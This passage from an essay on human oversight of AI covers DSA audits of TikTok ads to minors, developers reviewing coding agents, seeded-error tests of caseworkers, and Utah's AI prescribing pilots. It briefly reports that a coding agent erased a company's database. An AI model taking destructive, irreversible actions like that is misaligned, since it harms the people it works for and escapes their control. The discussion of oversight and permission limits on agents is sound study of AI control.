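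The researchers measured profiling by taking the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracting the share of ads on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. If 60% of a young gamer's ads were about games, compared with 10% for other minors, the effect would be 50 percentage points. They found no sign of profiling in the formal ads shown to minors (those that advertisers buy from TikTok). But paid partnerships and brands' own promotional videos, labelled or not, followed minors' interests, and the effect was five to eight times as strong as for adults' formal ads.

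TikTok can comply with the rule and still show minors commercial videos chosen to match their interests, because the DSA counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. An auditor who checked only formal ads would have correctly reported that TikTok complied, but would have missed these other videos.

The effect is large, but it comes from one account for each combination of age and interest. The fitness accounts were male and the others female, so gender may explain part of the apparent effect of interest. Simulated users also behave more predictably than real ones, and researchers have to rebuild them for each platform and question.

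Auditors also need to choose their decision rule carefully. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues suggest concluding that a platform profiles minors if minors don't see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults. Small audits rarely find a significant difference, so an auditor who followed this rule and tested badly would conclude that almost any platform profiles minors. The baseline in the TikTok audit avoids this problem.

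Under the DSA, a company can respond to a critical audit by changing auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, after relatively critical findings. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's latest audit, also by FTI, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

The European Commission can impose fines, but its process is slow. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission, 6 November 2026) concerns "rabbit holes" of similar videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the issues. According to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital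 rules*, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond before a final decision. The investigation began more than two years before these findings, while the feed adapts to a user within a day.

### Software agents

Software agents plan a task, use tools and act with little supervision. A coding agent can change a whole project in minutes, and one has erased a company's database. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They recruited the developers through professional contacts and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work. Twelve participants used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years' programming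 experience.

Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent wrote anything. They listed things it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and those who did mostly glanced at its log or noticed that it was taking unusually long. Afterwards they reviewed the code, sometimes thoroughly. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how the code worked, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

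Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code, and there was a lot of it. An agent that fixed one fault might also change something elsewhere, so they felt they had to review everything again. Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts:

- **Checking the plan instead of the work.** This fails when the agent departs from its plan.
- **Treating passed tests as proof.** If a shop wants a discount on orders over $100 and the agent gives it on orders of exactly $100 too, tests at $50 and $150 will both pass.
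- **Skimming.** Developers glanced over summaries, lists of functions or diagrams that the agent had drawn of its own code.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One participant released a feature in a programming language that they hadn't known a month earlier.

Some developers also gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases, but if they share half their errors, both will be wrong in about 5%.

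Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for a prototype but less convincing for code that handles payments. The study recorded what developers said they did, so it did not measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the authors' own company. Participants mostly gave agents small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about agents that work alone for hours.

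In software development, a single job can include some actions that are easy to reverse and others that are not. A developer can restore an earlier version of the code, but perhaps not a deleted customer database. The limits on an agent should therefore depend on the action. An agent could edit files freely in an isolated copy of the project, need approval to release code, and have no means of deleting live data. A useful rule for reviewing code would be that someone other than the agent writes the tests for anything customers depend on.

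### What carries over and what has to be rebuilt

| Part of the process | Carries over or rebuilt | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Named roles | Carries over | One person is responsible for each decision to intervene |
| Stated criteria | Carries over | Overseers write down what counts as a fault before they look for it |
| Records | Carries over | They log outputs, interventions and reasons |
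| Escalation | Carries over | Anyone who can't fix a problem knows whom to tell |
| Re-testing | Carries over | Someone repeats the tests after each significant change |
| Panel | Rebuilt | Controllers for flight paths, but teenagers and parents for a feed |
| Test cases | Rebuilt | Accented recordings for hiring, but false sensor readings for insulin |
| Thresholds | Rebuilt | Aircraft per sector, but the share of a feed devoted to one subject |
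| Timing | Rebuilt | Before release for an agent's code, but day and night for an insulin pump |

Gaube and colleagues call their template generalisable, and the completed forms support that. But the forms can't show that the arrangements work in any of the domains, because the template can describe a bad arrangement as fully as a good one.

The forms are better at exposing problems that many domains share than dangers specific to one. Unclear responsibility came up in both hiring and air traffic control, and alarm fatigue in both insulin delivery and head-CT scans. Identifying a domain-specific danger, such as an overseer who may lose consciousness, depends on a participant knowing the work. Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers required people who use the system as well as technical and governance experts.

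The DSA is a much larger test of a common procedure, with real auditors and possible fines, and it covers video sites, online shops and an encyclopedia. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined audit reports from 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. Scott and Jahangir add that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

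The shared procedure produced a report every year, but the reports didn't use a common measurement. If regulators required the same paired-account test of every video feed, they could compare TikTok with YouTube, but they would still need a different test for fake reviews on AliExpress.

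## Testing whether the oversight works

Regulators could run the same test on every video feed and still not know whether the people overseeing those feeds prevent any harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found a similar gap in government. The policies Green surveyed require people to oversee algorithms, but none requires an agency to test beforehand whether people can do this.

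### Green's argument

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, so the criticism applies to output review and not to audits across many cases.

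Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid such a restriction by having someone sign each output. Many of these laws also let people ask a human to reconsider a decision, but that helps only those who know to ask, and the harm may already have begun by then.

Another 14 documents rely on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, but Green argues that people often use this discretion badly. Police in London believed that a live face recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

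The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human input without defining it. They suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. But Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

Green argues that these policies also do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to use. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but let judges consider its scores in sentencing if they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

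Relying on oversight can also shift blame from the leaders who adopt a system to the staff who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's evidence is a good reason to distrust untested oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores.

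### Proof before use

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. Green would ban some uses outright, such as face recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous public tests and the stakes involved.

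| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must show through experiments that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests starting with quick online experiments with lay people, then testing practitioners, and monitoring them after adoption. The public or an elected body must then approve the agency's written case. One of Green's models for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

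### The cost of waiting, and the lack of a better safeguard

Testing takes time, and people may suffer while they wait. The Utah Department of Commerce cites a shortage of care in support of a pilot in which AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. It says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare.

Delaying software to test it can harm people, as can adopting it untested. Suppose a benefits agency decides 2,000 housing claims a month, and its caseworkers get 9% of them wrong. If new software would help them cut that to 4%, each month of testing would leave 100 claimants with avoidable errors. If the software would raise the rate to 12%, adopting it untested would produce 60 more errors every month until somebody noticed. A small pilot in which people still make every decision limits both risks. Green adds that an agency can pursue other reforms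 in the meantime.

Critics can also reply that human oversight may be the best safeguard available. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, and an agency that removed an untested reviewer might leave nothing to stop a wrong output from reaching the claimant. Green doesn't propose letting algorithms run without reviewers, so the disagreement is mostly about what an untested check can justify. An agency can sensibly keep an untested check as an extra precaution, but it shouldn't use that check to justify adopting a system it would otherwise reject.

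Democratic approval can become a formality as well, as it did when the Dutch parliament approved SyRI.

### Comparing the software, the people and the two together

The benefits agency can test its oversight on past claims whose correct amounts specialists have worked out. The software processes all the claims alone, and the agency randomly assigns each claim to a caseworker who uses the software or one who doesn't. For example, the software alone might get 7% of claims wrong, caseworkers alone 9%, and the two together 4%.

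The agency can compare the combination of software and human review with caseworkers alone to learn whether the software is worth adopting, and with the software alone to learn whether the review is worth its cost. If it made only the first comparison, it could credit its reviewers with an improvement that came entirely from the software.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 7% and 4%, the agency would need about 900 claims in each group. At 20 minutes per claim, that is 300 hours of work for each of the two groups that involve caseworkers. The agency could need fewer claims if it tested the same ones under each arrangement, provided no caseworker saw a claim twice.

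Other results besides accuracy are worth recording. In Langer and colleagues' report on the Dagstuhl seminar, the working group on evaluation also proposed measuring costs, reviewers' knowledge and mental workload, and how long reviewers take to resolve a problem.

Caseworkers who know they are in an experiment may be unusually careful, so the agency also has to follow outcomes after release. It could introduce the software in half its offices six months before the rest and compare error rates between the two groups. Appeals are a poor measure of errors because claimants who receive too much money rarely complain. A specialist should therefore recalculate a random sample of claims without seeing the earlier result. Green also wants agencies to check overrides for racial disparities, and notes that judges' use of risk scores has changed over time.

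### Seeded errors

The agency can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes in ordinary work by adding seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases. It invents 60 claims with wrong amounts and mixes them with 1,140 real ones over several weeks. Caseworkers know that the agency does this but not which claims are invented. A supervisor who has a list of the invented claims removes them before any payment goes out.

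Caseworkers catch 42 of the 60 seeded errors, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 80%, so the agency knows that caseworkers miss a substantial share, but not the exact share. The agency can't fairly rank individual caseworkers on these results, because if ten caseworkers each saw six seeded errors, one who caught three would have an interval from 19% to 81%.

The agency must also count wrong interventions. Suppose caseworkers changed 77 of the 1,140 real claims, and specialists find that 56 changes fixed an error and 21 made a correct amount wrong. If caseworkers catch 70% of real errors, as they did with seeded ones, the software made about 56 ÷ 0.70 = 80 errors, and 24 of them remain. Adding the 21 new errors gives 45, so the review cut the total from about 80 to 45. At the low end of the interval for the catch rate, 42 of the software's errors would remain.

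This estimate depends on whether seeded errors resemble real ones. Suppose caseworkers caught 28 of 30 seeded arithmetic mistakes and 14 of 30 seeded errors from missing records, for an overall catch rate of 70%. If 80% of the software's real errors come from missing records and the rest are arithmetic mistakes, the expected catch rate for real errors is 56%.

The specialist's random recalculations are a better source of realistic seeds than past appeals because they can also find errors that nobody else noticed. Seeding makes errors more common than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert. The agency can reduce this effect by spreading the seeds over a longer period, though it will then wait longer for a result.

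### Testing compliance with the law

An organisation could satisfy an inspector without testing whether its oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2026), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, describe a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. Their 2025 version, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, gives examples of items an auditor might draw from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, such as whether the overseer has been told about their tendency to trust the system too much and whether a stop button exists.

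A checklist can have any level of detail. Empirical tests measure the effect of oversight directly, but they require experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat these tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. For some duties, such as preventing unfairness, testers also face the oracle problem, which is the difficulty of determining what the correct result should be.

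Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by adding a test when the checklist result is unclear. But reviewers who catch nothing can still clearly pass a checklist, so requiring a small test with planted errors at every high-risk deployment would be safer.

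Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, and Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examined the legal implications of trying to remove this bias from oversight in a 2025 paper. An inspector can test awareness with a questionnaire, but a caseworker could answer every question correctly and still accept all 60 seeded errors. The share of errors caught is closer to what the law is meant to protect.

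### How good the reviewers have to be

READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues use to decide whether an AI agent is fit for deployment, includes the reviewers' performance in the calculation. If the agent handles a share *c* of cases without review and gets a share *a* of those right, and a share *h* of the reviewed cases end up right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

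An organisation can measure *h* or assume it. In their study of agents that audit patient records, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* was 90%, because nobody had reviewed the cases the agents would have passed to human reviewers. Their results therefore don't show that human review works that well. The assumption also capped overall accuracy at 90%, because every agent got fewer than 90% of its unreviewed cases right.

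Chatrath and colleagues also calculated how low *h* could fall before an arrangement missed its target. They used 375 cases to choose each agent's rule for requesting review and another 375 to test it. The target was 76% for the two agents with nearly equal accuracy. The one that needed more review also needed better reviewers, with a minimum *h* of 80.5% compared with 67.7% for the other.

A hospital could compare these minimums with the results of its own seeded test. Suppose 40 of every 100 reviewed cases are wrong, and clinicians correct 70% of those but introduce errors into 5 of the 60 right ones. Then 28 + 55 = 83 cases end up right, which is enough for either agent. If clinicians correct only 57% of the wrong cases, about 78 end up right, which is too few for the first agent.

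Better reviewers aren't always enough for an oversight process to meet its target. One agent sent only 10.9% of cases for review and reached an estimated 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't have raised that limit to 76%, because they saw so few cases.

### When Utah's doctors can check less

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. According to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

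The table shows the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the 95% confidence level, after a run of samples with no errors found. It uses the calculation behind the rule of three and assumes one decision per patient and 20 decisions in each weekly sample.

| Clean run | If physicians notice every error | If they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Next 400 patients | 0.7% | 1.1% |
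| One weekly sample of 20 | 13.9% | 19.9% |
| 40 weekly samples | 0.4% | 0.5% |

After 100 cases with no errors found, an error rate of up to 3 per 100 patients is still plausible, even if the reviewing physicians made no mistakes. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, which are usually easy to stop using, but is far too high for insulin. The change at the 100th patient is also the most important, because physicians can no longer stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient.

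All 500 clean cases would lower the bound to 0.6%, but they might not include the patients most at risk. If one patient in 1,000 has an allergy that the AI overlooks, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 has it. The company could check for this error sooner by submitting made-up records of patients with that allergy.

The weekly sample detects large changes better than small ones. If a software update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 20 would include at least one error in 64% of weeks. At 1%, it would do so in only 18% of weeks, and the first error would take five or six weeks to appear on average. Pooling 40 weeks of samples gives a tighter bound on the error rate, but only if the software and the mix of patients stay the same.

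Reaching a set number of patients, such as 100, is a poor reason by itself to relax review, because it doesn't show that the AI has performed well. Utah's agreement with Legion also requires a minimum rate of agreement between physicians and the AI. The rate must be above 98% for the first 250 requests, which physicians review before the prescription goes out, and above 99% for the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random samples follow. Legion could pass with four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second, so true disagreement rates as high as about 3.6% and 1.6% would still be plausible.

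If oversight is measured by how often a physician agrees with the AI, a physician who approves everything without reading it gets the best possible score, 100%. Agreement is good evidence that oversight works only if the physician decides before seeing the AI's answer, or has shown in a seeded test that they catch its mistakes.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for common medicines, counts cases separately for each class of drug, so a good record with blood pressure pills can't justify less review of asthma medicines. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class and about 10% at random after that. If they found no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 1.2%.

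A sound rule would relax review only when the upper bound on the error rate falls below a preset limit and the reviewers have passed their own test. It should also specify when full review resumes. Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the cases it handles. Reviewers need retesting even when the software hasn't changed, because their skills can fade, as the World Economic Forum also warns in *The oversight paradox* (2026).

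### When the oversight fails its test

Suppose the benefits agency had decided that caseworkers must catch at least 80% of seeded errors. They caught 42 of 60, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors on average would catch 42 or fewer only about one time in 20. The agency can redesign the oversight, narrow the software's use or stop using it.

**Redesign** makes sense when the test reveals a cause the agency can fix. Caseworkers missed 16 of the 30 errors caused by missing records, so the agency could show them which records the software used. It should then retest them with new seeded errors and limit the number of attempts, so that they can't eventually pass by luck.

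**Narrowing** works when failures are concentrated in cases the agency can identify beforehand. The agency could let the software handle claims with complete records and have caseworkers calculate the rest. Legion's pilot has had such limits from the start. The AI can't issue new prescriptions or change doses, and it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy.

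**Stopping** use of the system is the right choice when neither remedy brings the errors below the limit, or when the system's purpose is unacceptable however well people check it. Green argues that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, and abandon it if it can't.

Someone needs the authority to make that decision. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state immediately suspend Doctronic's pilot, partly because patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making this recommendation, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that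 the state declined. The state's AI office said that comparisons with clinicians' decisions had found no incident above minor-to-moderate risk.

If the state and the board had agreed on a stopping rule before the launch, both would have known what evidence would end the pilot. An agency also has to be able to work without the software once it stops, so the benefits agency should keep enough caseworkers practiced in calculating claims by hand.
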